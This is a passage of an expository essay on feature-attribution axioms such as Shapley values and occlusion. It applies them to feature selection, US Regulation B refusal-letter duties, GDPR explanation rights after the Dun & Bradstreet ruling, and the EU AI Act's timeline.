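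Other ways of combining abductive explanations give different rankings. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender that approves anyone over 20 who needs money for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three conditions has three abductive explanations. The repaired Shapley value gives 5/12 each to her credit score and bank balance, and 1/12 each to her age and purpose.

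Biradar and colleagues' *Holler–Packel index* counts the explanations that contain each feature, so all four features get 1. Their *Deegan–Packel index* splits one point equally among the features in each explanation, which gives 1 each to the credit score and bank balance and 1/2 each to age and purpose. They prove that each index is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so uniqueness is no reason to choose one over the other here either. For most common kinds of model, finding even one abductive explanation can take too long to be practical.

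### Selecting features for training

To choose features for a smaller model, an engineer can treat the features as players in a game and the model's accuracy as the payoff. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains how the axioms help with feature selection. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never improves the fit, and linearity makes the values from two datasets add up to those for the pooled data. But Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), use toy games to argue that the axioms can also hinder feature selection.

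Attributions that satisfy symmetry and completeness can mislead an engineer who uses them to select features when some features are redundant. Suppose credit use raises a model's accuracy by 8 percentage points, another field is an exact copy of it, and income always adds 5. Symmetry requires the two copies to get equal values, and completeness requires all three values to add up to 13, so the copies get 4 each and income gets 5. If the engineer keeps only the top feature, she chooses income and gains 5 points instead of 8. If she drops every feature below 4.5, she loses both copies and all 8 points. She can avoid both errors by dropping one feature at a time and recalculating, because the remaining copy then gets 8.

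A feature can also have a positive Shapley value even if the best model doesn't need it. For example, if three features raise accuracy by 3, 7 and 10 points on their own, and any combination does only as well as its best member, their Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, although the third feature alone gives the full 10-point gain. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that the axioms should refer to every possible submodel, or that importance should be additive when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. In the example with the copies, the value of 4 for credit use is neither the model's gain from adding it first nor its loss from dropping it last.

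Asymmetric Shapley values have a clearer meaning here. If the engineer puts the features she wants to keep before all the others, their values add up to the accuracy that the model gains from them alone. The values of the remaining features add up to the accuracy she would lose by dropping them. Frye and colleagues tested this on one-second brain recordings, each with 178 time steps, by adding the steps in order. The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values stayed fairly even. They then trained a separate model on the steps up to each point, and its accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values. The result means that about 25 steps are enough, not that the first 25 are special, since each recording is an arbitrary piece of brain activity.

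Some methods choose a set of features instead of scoring each one. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that these methods satisfy a different form of symmetry: if a feature in a best set is replaced with an interchangeable one, the result is also a best set. This suits the engineer better, because she can keep one copy of credit use and drop the other. These methods don't seem to satisfy anything like completeness or linearity, and the axioms they do satisfy don't single out one method.

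The table assumes that the baseline and value function suit the use.

| Use | Axioms that help | Axioms that are idle | Axioms that can get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for a whole score | Completeness, linearity, dummy | Symmetry, since any split of a joint effect gives the right total | Continuity, if the output jumps |
| Finding whether a model uses a suspect feature | Dummy; sensitivity (a), if the baseline differs only in that feature | Linearity | Symmetry, if some routes of influence are acceptable |
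| Recourse | Dummy, slightly | Completeness, linearity, symmetry | Continuity |
| Ranking the main reasons | Dummy, symmetry | Completeness, if only the order matters | Completeness and linearity together, if every reason must be relevant to this prediction |
| Selecting features for training | Dummy; symmetry in the form that allows swaps | Linearity, unless the engineer pools datasets | Symmetry and completeness together, if features are redundant |

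## What do US credit rules require of an attribution?

US law regulates in some detail how a lender chooses the main reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her she has a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, explains this duty in its official *Comment for 1002.9*. That comment remains in force, although the agency has withdrawn its separate advice on refusal letters for decisions that involve AI models.

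### What the letter must contain

Five comments on paragraph 9(b)(2) of the regulation matter most for attributions:

- *Comment 1*: The lender must disclose the principal reasons. The regulation sets no number, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- *Comment 2*: The reasons must relate to, and accurately describe, factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
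- *Comment 3*: The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived there for too short a time.
- *Comment 4*: If a scoring system made the decision, the letter may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. A lender that refused someone because of the age of her car must say so, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.
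- *Comment 5*: The regulation requires no single method for choosing the reasons. The comment describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that gives "substantially similar" results.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the lender refused the application. If the lender automatically refuses everyone with a bankruptcy, the letter must name the bankruptcy, and attributions for a credit score that played no part in the refusal wouldn't explain it. If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used, with up to four key factors behind it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries. That list explains the score, not the lender's decision, and doesn't satisfy Regulation B.

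### Two lawful baselines

Both methods in comment 5 pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method averages over all applicants, and the other averages only over those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. In attribution terms, these two groups are different baseline distributions.

For a scorecard that adds up points, the axioms lead to exactly the same gaps. Write the scorecard as

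score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

where gₖ(xₖ) is the number of points for factor k.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that completeness, dummy and linearity together make each factor's attribution equal to the change in its own term. The attribution to factor k for customer x, relative to a baseline customer x′, is therefore gₖ(xₖ) − gₖ(x′ₖ). Averaging this over all baseline customers in the comparison group gives gₖ(xₖ) minus the group's average points for factor k.

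This is the gap in comment 5, and it is negative where the applicant falls short. Interventional Shapley values, which fill in absent features from the comparison group, therefore give the same ranking of reasons as the comment. Any other method that satisfies the three axioms for each baseline also gives this ranking once we average its attributions over the group.

The lender has to average applicants' points. Suppose half of all applicants have missed no payments and earn 30 points each, and the other half have missed two and earn none. The average is 15 points. An applicant who has missed one payment earns 5, which is 10 points short. If the lender instead used an imaginary average customer as its single baseline, that customer would also have missed one payment and earned 5 points, so the shortfall would disappear. The lender would be using Baseline Shapley correctly but not following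 comment 5.

The choice between the two groups can change the main reason. This hypothetical scorecard has three factors. "Inquiries" are lenders' recent requests for the applicant's credit file.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average near the pass mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 40 | −20 | 25 | −5 |
| Credit history | 35 | 45 | −10 | 48 | −13 |
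| Inquiries | 10 | 22 | −12 | 12 | −2 |
| Total | 65 | 107 | −42 | 85 | −20 |

If the lender compares her with all applicants, the main reason for her denial is credit use, followed by inquiries. If it compares her with people who barely passed, the main reason is her credit history, followed by credit use, and inquiries hardly matter. The lender could list all three factors, but a real scorecard may have a dozen, and then the choice of comparison group affects which ones appear in the letter. Comment 4 forbids leaving out a principal reason, but comment 5 lets the lender choose the comparison that determines which reasons are principal.

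The pass-mark comparison seems better suited to explaining a refusal, since people who just passed did almost as badly as this applicant on inquiries. It also always produces a reason. The applicant scored below the pass mark and everyone in the group scored at or above it, so the gaps add up to a negative number and at least one of them must be negative. The comparison with all applicants may not produce a reason. If a lender refuses most people, the average total might be 60 with a pass mark of 85, and an applicant with 65 points could be above average on every factor. The lender would then have no shortfall to report, but would still have to give her a reason.

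The baseline can also go out of date. Comment 5 lets the lender calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or while using it. If credit use has risen generally since the lender built the scorecard, the old averages will make high credit use look more unusual than it now is.

### From duties to axioms

| Duty | Properties that help | What the lender still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Name only factors actually scored | Dummy, applied to the model itself | How broad the label for each factor can be |
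| Leave out no principal reason | A sound ranking, and attributions that can't all be zero | How large a gap makes a reason principal |
| Usually give no more than four reasons | A sound ranking | Which related fields to group together |
| Agree with a method in comment 5 | Completeness, dummy and linearity, if the scorecard is additive | The comparison group, and how to treat interactions |

The duty to name only scored factors is a good reason to prefer interventional to conditional Shapley values. Suppose the lender in the example also records a field that always matches credit use but earns no points, and the other factors are independent. Compared with all applicants, conditional values would split the gap of −20 equally between credit use and the unscored field, giving each −10. The letter would then wrongly list inquiries, at −12, as the main reason, and might also name the unscored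 field. Interventional values give the unscored field zero and leave credit use first.

Leaving unscored fields out of the calculation solves only part of this problem. Conditional values can still shift attribution between two correlated scored factors, so the ranking may not match the points the applicant lost on each factor.

Completeness matters less than the ranking, since the letter contains no numbers. On an additive scorecard, occlusion also gives the same gaps as the Shapley value. But a complete method can't give every factor zero when the scores differ, so completeness prevents the failure in the earlier example of a bankruptcy and a recent default. Occlusion gave both factors zero, which would leave the lender with no reason to put in the letter.

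Most credit models convert points into a probability of default, and the lender has to decide which of the two to explain. With a single baseline, the choice doesn't affect the Shapley ranking of an additive scorecard. The difference between the Shapley values of factors i and j is a weighted sum, over the sets S that contain neither, of

f(S with i added) − f(S with j added)

If factor i lowers the applicant's score by more points than factor j, the difference between their effects has the same sign for every S. Converting points into a probability changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so the order of the reasons stays the same. This argument fails if the lender averages over a group of baseline customers, because the conversion can shrink a large difference measured against one customer more than several small differences measured against others. A lender that uses either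 group in comment 5 should therefore calculate the attributions in points, as the comment does.

### What is "substantially similar" when factors interact?

The two methods approved in Comment 5 require each factor to have its own score. Factors in a model with interactions don't have separate scores, so the two methods give no result to compare with another method's.

Suppose a customer who just passes has 85 points. The model takes off 10 points for a short credit history, and 18 for high credit use combined with many inquiries, although neither of those two costs anything alone. An applicant with all three problems scores 57. These are three ways to attribute the 28 points she lost:

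| Method | Credit use | Inquiries | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | −9 | −9 | −10 |
| Occlusion, which corrects one problem at a time | −18 | −18 | −10 |
| Adding one problem at a time to the customer who passed | 0 | 0 | −10 |

All three methods reproduce the gaps in comment 5 on an additive scorecard. If that were enough to make a method's results substantially similar, all three would be acceptable here too, even though Baseline Shapley ranks credit history first and occlusion ranks it last. The method in the last row leaves out the causes of 18 of the 28 lost points, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to disclose every principal reason. Neither the comment nor the axioms give a basis for choosing between the other two. The lender could approximate its model with an additive scorecard and apply comment 5 to that, but the letter would then explain the approximation,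 which may miss the interaction that led to the refusal.

It seems more accurate to treat credit use and inquiries as one factor when ranking, because the model scores their combination. The pair then gets −18 under all of these methods, ahead of credit history at −10. The letter can name both features without explaining how they combine, because comment 3 doesn't require that explanation. This grouping works for one interaction between two features. A model with hundreds of overlapping interactions has no such obvious groups, and its lender would need a better argument for the attribution method it uses.

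### Baseline Shapley in a refusal letter

A team at Wells Fargo worked out such an approach in detail. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare each refused applicant with one reference customer whom the lender would accept, and divide the difference in predicted risk among the features. They measure risk in log-odds, a scale on which many credit models are additive or nearly so. If the model contains a product b · x₁ · x₂, the first feature's share of its change is

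b × (x₁ − x₁′) × (x₂ + x₂′)/2

where x′ is the reference customer. Each feature's change therefore counts at the average of the other feature's two values. Nair and colleagues derive this rule from simple cases before showing that it is Baseline Shapley. They consider an exact calculation practical for up to about 20 features. They reject LIME for this purpose, because a straight-line fit near the refused applicant may be useless at a distant reference customer.

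To demonstrate the method, they simulated 50,000 credit-card customers with ten features and trained a neural network to predict default within 18 months. They constrained it so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. The constraint did not reduce accuracy. The network had an AUC of 0.797 on new customers, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained one. The lender in the example refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%.

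One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%. Her short credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference from the reference customer, and inquiries in the past 12 months for 31.2%. Another had a risk of 85.8%, and her four largest attributions were these:

| Feature | Share of the difference |
|---|---|
| Accounts at least 30 days late | 31.3% |
| Amount past due | 28.9% |
| Credit age | 26.5% |
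| Accounts at least 60 days late | 16.6% |

In a letter based on this list, three of the four reasons would be about late payment. Nair and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with correlated features grouped, so that each group is added or removed as a whole. Late payment then accounted for 75.7% of the difference and credit age for 30.2%. Nothing else counted against her, so the letter needs only two reasons. Grouping also avoids running the model on strange combinations, such as a customer with several late accounts and nothing past due.

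The choice of reference customer is less convincing. Nair and colleagues write that any reference point will work, which is mathematically true. But theirs combines the 75th percentile of every feature and has a predicted risk of only 1.6%, so it represents neither of the groups in comment 5. The applicant with a risk of 29.4% was barely over the limit, and only about 7% of her distance from the reference customer, on the log-odds scale, lies beyond it. So the attributions mostly explain why she isn't an excellent customer, and comparing her with people who just passed might produce different reasons.

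They also describe a common practice of comparing applicants with the best or nearly the best possible value of each feature. On a scorecard, this favours the factors that can change the score by the most points. Such a factor could be listed first even for an applicant who did as well on it as most people the lender accepts. One alternative they mention is to compare the applicant with the nearest point at which the lender would say yes. This is closer to the pass-mark comparison, but it uses one hypothetical customer chosen separately for each applicant, while comment 5 uses the average of a group of real customers.

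Nair and colleagues also want credit models to be continuous. A model made of steps can give two almost identical applicants clearly different risk estimates, and Nair and colleagues think no lender could justify that difference in a letter. They make the same criticism of scorecards that sort values into bands and of models built from decision trees. Regulation B does not require continuity, and any approval cutoff separates nearly identical applicants even if the model is continuous.

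### Do the tools on the market find the reasons?

A lender usually buys or downloads the software that chooses the reasons it gives for a credit decision. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab to test tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, and several open-source tools. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth helped fund the work.

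The data came from a large credit bureau and covered a representative sample of American consumers between 2009 and 2017. Every company had to explain the same four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network that used only a few features, a tree-based model, and a large neural network that used hundreds. Four companies also supplied their own models, including a random forest and a tree-based model with constraints like those in the Wells Fargo example.

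Blattner and Spiess used two main tests of whether a tool had found the features relevant to a refusal. They checked whether other applicants with similar credit characteristics were also likely to be refused. They also changed the features the tool had named in a favourable direction and compared the fall in predicted risk with the fall from changing randomly chosen features or features closely correlated with the named ones.

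Some tools passed both tests, even on the complex models. Others did no better than the correlated features, or even than features picked at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models. The study also covered discrimination and risk management, and no tool was best at every task. Results depended on both the tool and how the user set it up.

Some tools did no better than a random choice, which is worrying because that is a low standard for a legal document. The comparison with correlated features is more demanding and closer to comment 2, because a letter should name the factor that the lender scored, not another that is correlated with it. But neither test measures the gaps in comment 5. If changing a feature lowers the risk, that change would help the applicant, but the feature may not be what set her apart from the people who passed.

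The tools that did well on these tests also largely agreed with each other, especially after Blattner and Spiess allowed for related features. For example, a complex model may have separate fields for mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two good tools can pick different ones. Most of these disagreements disappeared when they counted all three fields as mortgage delinquency. Some of the disagreement in other studies may also come from comparing single fields when a letter would use one phrase for several of them.

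The credit bureau required the study's researchers to hide the names of some features, so they couldn't translate the results into the phrases that lenders use in letters. With real data, they also had no list of correct reasons. They could show that one tool's features were more relevant than another's, but not that any tool had found the principal reasons.

### What the CFPB has withdrawn and changed

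The CFPB used to publish more specific advice about AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added that a lender using such algorithms may not tick reasons on the agency's sample form that don't accurately and specifically describe its actual reasons. As the law firm Cooley explained in *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023), a lender that refused someone credit because of her shopping couldn't just write "purchasing history" but would have to give details such as the type of shop or what she bought.

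The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it was reducing its enforcement and would not give priority to cases against companies that depart from the old guidance. Its web page for Circular 2023-03 now shows only a notice that the content has been archived.

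The legal duty hasn't changed, because it comes from Regulation B. Comments 2 and 4 still require accurate reasons and forbid leaving out a principal one, whatever kind of model the lender uses. According to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*, a circular is a statement of policy that imposes no legal requirements on lenders. State attorneys general and other federal regulators also enforce consumer finance laws, so a lender can't rely on the CFPB's current priorities.

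Lenders no longer have the agency's guidance on how specific a label must be, which matters to anyone who groups features. One of the surviving comments uses "delinquent credit obligations" as an example of a proper reason, so a group for late payments looks safe. A group called "purchasing history" would still be risky. The circular that rejected this phrase is no longer in effect, but the law still requires specific reasons.

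In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes liability under the Act for *disparate impact*, the unjustified, disproportionate effect of a neutral policy on a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It doesn't amend the section on refusal letters or the comments on that section. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

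These changes affect a different use of attributions, finding which features make a model refuse one group more often than another. The federal Act now gives lenders less reason to look for these features, but the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still make lenders liable for disparate impact. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced on October 29 that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations had challenged the rule in federal court. The lender's duty to give its principal reasons for a refusal does not depend on the outcome of the case, because the rule did not change the comments on refusal letters.

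## Does European law favour methods with axioms?

Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, first published in 2019, suggests that European law might favour methods with axioms. Molnar writes that where the law requires explanations, as in the European Union, "the Shapley value might be the only legally compliant method", because it rests on a solid theory and distributes the effects fairly. He adds that he isn't a lawyer and that this is only his intuition about what the law requires.

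The relevant provisions of the EU's data protection law and its AI Act don't name any attribution method or axiom. A regulator might well prefer a method with proven properties to one that a lender has tuned by hand, but Molnar is right only if Shapley values do something these laws require and other methods don't.

### Fair to features, fair to people

Molnar uses "fairly" in Shapley's sense, to describe how a method divides credit among features. Suppose a lender's scorecard takes 10 points off every woman's score, and half of its customers are women. With all customers as the baseline, the interventional Shapley value for sex is −5 for each woman and +5 for each man. This division satisfies all of Shapley's axioms and describes the scorecard correctly, but the lender still treats women unfairly.

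Here the attribution at least shows the penalty. Suppose the lender removed sex from the scorecard and instead took off points for part-time work, which more women than men do. Sex would then get zero, as the dummy axiom requires, but women might still lose almost as many points on average. When Frye and colleagues retrained the census network, the attribution for sex similarly disappeared but the predictions hardly changed.

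Symmetry can cause the same confusion. It requires equal attributions for interchangeable features, whereas equal treatment is about how a lender treats two people. European data protection law requires companies to give people certain information so that the processing of their data is fair and transparent. "Fair" here refers to the treatment of people, so a lender can't meet that duty just by dividing a score fairly among its features.

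### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. People can ask for this information under Article 15, and Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide it without being asked. Lawyers long debated whether the right included an explanation of an individual decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 27, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled that it does.

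The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, identified as CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that calculates the score.

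Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although she had just been refused a €10 contract.

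Even a true statement that the weights were equal wouldn't have told her why. Suppose a score adds up three factors, each running from 0 to 1 and worth up to 100 points. The average customer has 0.6 on every factor and scores 180, while the applicant has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 and scores 150. Compared with the average customer, her attributions are +10, +10 and −50. Any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity gives these figures, which explain her low score far better than the equal weights do. Molnar's preference for a method with axioms looks sensible here.

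The Vienna court responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The values for each factor are close to attributions. If the score is their sum, subtracting a baseline customer's values turns them into attributions.

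### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice ruled, without adopting the expert's list, that CK could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complex.

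The court based this on the explanation's purpose. The GDPR gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. The court also compared translations of "meaningful" and treated their meanings as complementary. The Dutch version emphasises usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Spanish importance, while the English word can mean either easy to understand or of some value. A chart of Shapley values could have all these qualities, but the axioms don't guarantee any of them.

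The dummy axiom helps a little with the duty to say which data the company used, because the explanation then leaves out data that the model ignores. But data that the model uses can also get an attribution of zero, so the company would do better to list the model's inputs.

The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" is a reason to be wary of explanations based on a simpler substitute model, such as the linear model that LIME fits, unless the substitute closely matches the real one. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with implementation invariance. Suppose one lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy before scoring the other applicants, while a second lender builds the same rule into a single model. If the two systems always give the same applicant the same result, implementation invariance requires the same attributions for both. But their procedures differ, and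 the first lender should probably tell a bankrupt applicant that it never scored her.

The judgment does not require the parts of an explanation to add up to the score. The duty to be concise even works against completeness when there are hundreds of features, because the company would have to omit most attributions or combine them into one item, "other factors".

### How different data would have changed the result

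The Court of Justice also said that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That explanation is counterfactual, and a method can satisfy completeness without providing it.

Suppose an applicant has recently moved house and changed jobs. A baseline customer who has done neither scores 70, the pass mark is 58, and the applicant scores 50. The table shows two models that could have produced her score.

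| Model | Attributions: address, job | Score if she had not moved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem costs 10 points | −10, −10 | 60 | Accept |
| Either problem costs 20 points, and having both costs no more | −10, −10 | 50 | Refuse |

Both models treat the two problems alike, so symmetry requires their attributions to be equal, and completeness requires them to add up to −20. Any method that satisfies both axioms therefore assigns −10 to each problem in both models. The applicant would have been accepted at her old address under the first model but not the second, so she cannot learn this from the attributions alone. Bilodeau and colleagues' random-guessing theorem leads to a similar conclusion about small changes near the input.

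Occlusion, which doesn't satisfy completeness, does better here. It gives −10 for each problem in the first model and zero for each in the second. The size of each value is how much her score would improve without that problem. The zeros would be a poor summary of why she was refused, but they are the correct answer to the question the court mentioned. The company could also answer that question without an attribution method, by changing the address in her record and running the model again.

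These counterfactuals cover more than recourse. The expert in CK's case mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data involved. CK can't change her date of birth, but if she learnt that the company would have accepted an otherwise identical customer ten years older, she might have grounds to contest the decision. A tool that recommends only changes people can make would leave this out, as would a Shapley method whose baseline customer is the same age as the applicant.

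The court didn't specify which variations a company should report. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 1,023 ways to change at least one of them, so a concise explanation has to be selective. The court also said that a national court could accept this kind of explanation, without making it a requirement. A company might therefore be able to comply by describing its main criteria well, perhaps illustrating them with attributions.

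### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, and the National Law Review notes that they include credit assessment. Two articles of the Act deal with explanations.

| Provision | Who informs whom | What they must explain | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company handling the data informs the person | The logic of an automated decision | Since May 25, 2018 |
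| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a system informs the organisation using it | How the system works and how to interpret its output | From December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a system informs the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Since August 2, 2026, but with little practical effect so far |

If a lender bought its credit model from a vendor, Article 13 would require the vendor to make the system transparent enough for the lender, as the *deployer*, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which reproduces the amended text, the vendor's instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". "Complete" here describes the information, not whether attributions add up. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the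 system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* connects explainability techniques with several of these clauses. A vendor could therefore use SHAP to help meet its duty. But a loan officer can't interpret SHAP values properly without knowing the baseline, how the method fills in absent features and how much the results vary between runs. The axioms don't supply that information, so the vendor would have to include it in the instructions.

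According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person significantly affected by a decision has the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if the decision relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right covers every system in that list except those for critical infrastructure. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

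Attributions can describe the main elements of a decision only if the model's score largely determined it. As under US Regulation B, the reasons have to come from the stage that produced the refusal, which may be a loan officer's review rather than the model. Nobody can calculate Shapley values for the officer's judgement, because that would mean asking her to decide the same case again with many combinations of facts removed.

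BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main consumer organisation, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should also guide how courts read Article 86. It says an explanation must help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. BEUC may be reading more into Article 86 than a court would, because the article mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, though its wording and aims are similar to the GDPR's. If BEUC is right, attributions would make up an even smaller part of the explanation, since they don't show whether anyone validated the model or checked its output.

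Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. CK wouldn't need it because she could rely on the GDPR. The article mainly helps people when a human makes the decision with help from an AI system, because the GDPR right may not apply then. An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because it remains secondary to the GDPR.

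### When the AI Act's duties start

Articles 13 and 86 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13. These sections will apply to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the August 2, 2026 date.

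But Article 86 may cover almost no decisions yet. It concerns high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 arguably already applies, because Annex III itself lists the uses. However, the European Union also amended the rules for existing systems. For a high-risk system on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to the companies that provide or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date.

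Read literally, this covers every credit model that lenders use today. A private lender could keep an unchanged model after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives August 2, 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, but the amended regulation takes precedence.

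### When the company chooses its own explanation

In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with the requirements of the GDPR, product safety and liability law, and the duty of people who manage others' affairs to check that advice is plausible. Each area of law required different properties, and existing methods didn't fully provide them. The main gaps were in showing that an explanation is correct and how confident one can be in it. These differing requirements count against the idea that only one method could comply. The axioms don't fill the gaps, since a sampled Shapley value can be far from the exact one even if the full set of values adds up perfectly.

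Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They point out that when the law requires an explanation, the company providing it and the person receiving it usually have opposing interests. Different methods and settings give different explanations of the same decision, and there is often no way to show that one of them is the true one. The company can therefore choose the explanation that suits it best. Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanation methods are unsuitable for achieving the law's aims in such cases.

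This could support Molnar's suggestion, because a rule requiring Shapley values would stop companies from switching to LIME whenever they preferred its answer. But fixing any method in advance would prevent switching just as well, even if that method satisfied fewer axioms. A company required to use Shapley values could also still choose the baseline, so a credit agency could play down CK's address by comparing her only with people at similar addresses. Counterfactuals have the same weakness, because a company can choose which of many true ones to report.

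An outsider can at least check a counterfactual by running the model, and the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to prevent this. It ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision simply because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore doesn't allow Austria's general rule that trade secrets take priority over a person's right of access. If a company told CK that a different address would have made no difference, an authority with access to the model could test this by changing the address in her record.

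## How can a method be tested against the requirement itself?

Lenders, engineers and auditors can test attribution methods much as an authority could test the explanation given to CK. They have to turn the requirement into a question whose answer they can check, such as whether a particular applicant's score would rise if she used less of her credit.

Axioms can rule out some methods at the start. For example, an engineer who needs proof that a model uses the weekday can reject any method that violates the dummy axiom. Several methods will usually remain. *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks applied to electrocardiograms, concludes that researchers have no agreed way to tell which attribution method, if any, suits a given prediction problem. It recommends validating the method on the task itself.

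### Querying the model directly

The simplest approach does without attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing about a model's behaviour near an input, end *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* with a test that works. To find out whether the output depends on a feature near an input, an engineer takes these steps:

1. Choose a range δ for the feature, and the smallest change in output that matters, ε.
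2. Draw n random values of the feature within that range and run the model on each, keeping the other features fixed.
3. Answer "yes" if any output differs from the original one.

This test never says "yes" wrongly, so its specificity is 1. It can miss a change if the output differs from the original only in a narrow part of the range. To limit how narrow that part can be, the engineer needs to know a bound L on the model's steepness, meaning that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. If the output differs by ε at some point, it must then still differ everywhere closer than ε/L to that point. This stretch has a length of 2ε/L, so each query lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and

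sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose L is 1, the feature can change by 5%, and a change of 1% in the output matters. Each query then has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five queries have a 92% chance.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features change together, because a query must land in the right stretch for every feature at once. With p features, the chance that a query does so is (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. For ten features, such as ten pixels covered by a watermark, it is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. The formula from Bilodeau and colleagues gives a sensitivity of 88% for 20,000 queries and reaches 90% at about 22,000, although they say that roughly 20,000 queries give over 90%. Reaching 90% for 20 features would take about 210 million queries. They also prove that no strategy for choosing queries avoids this exponential growth.

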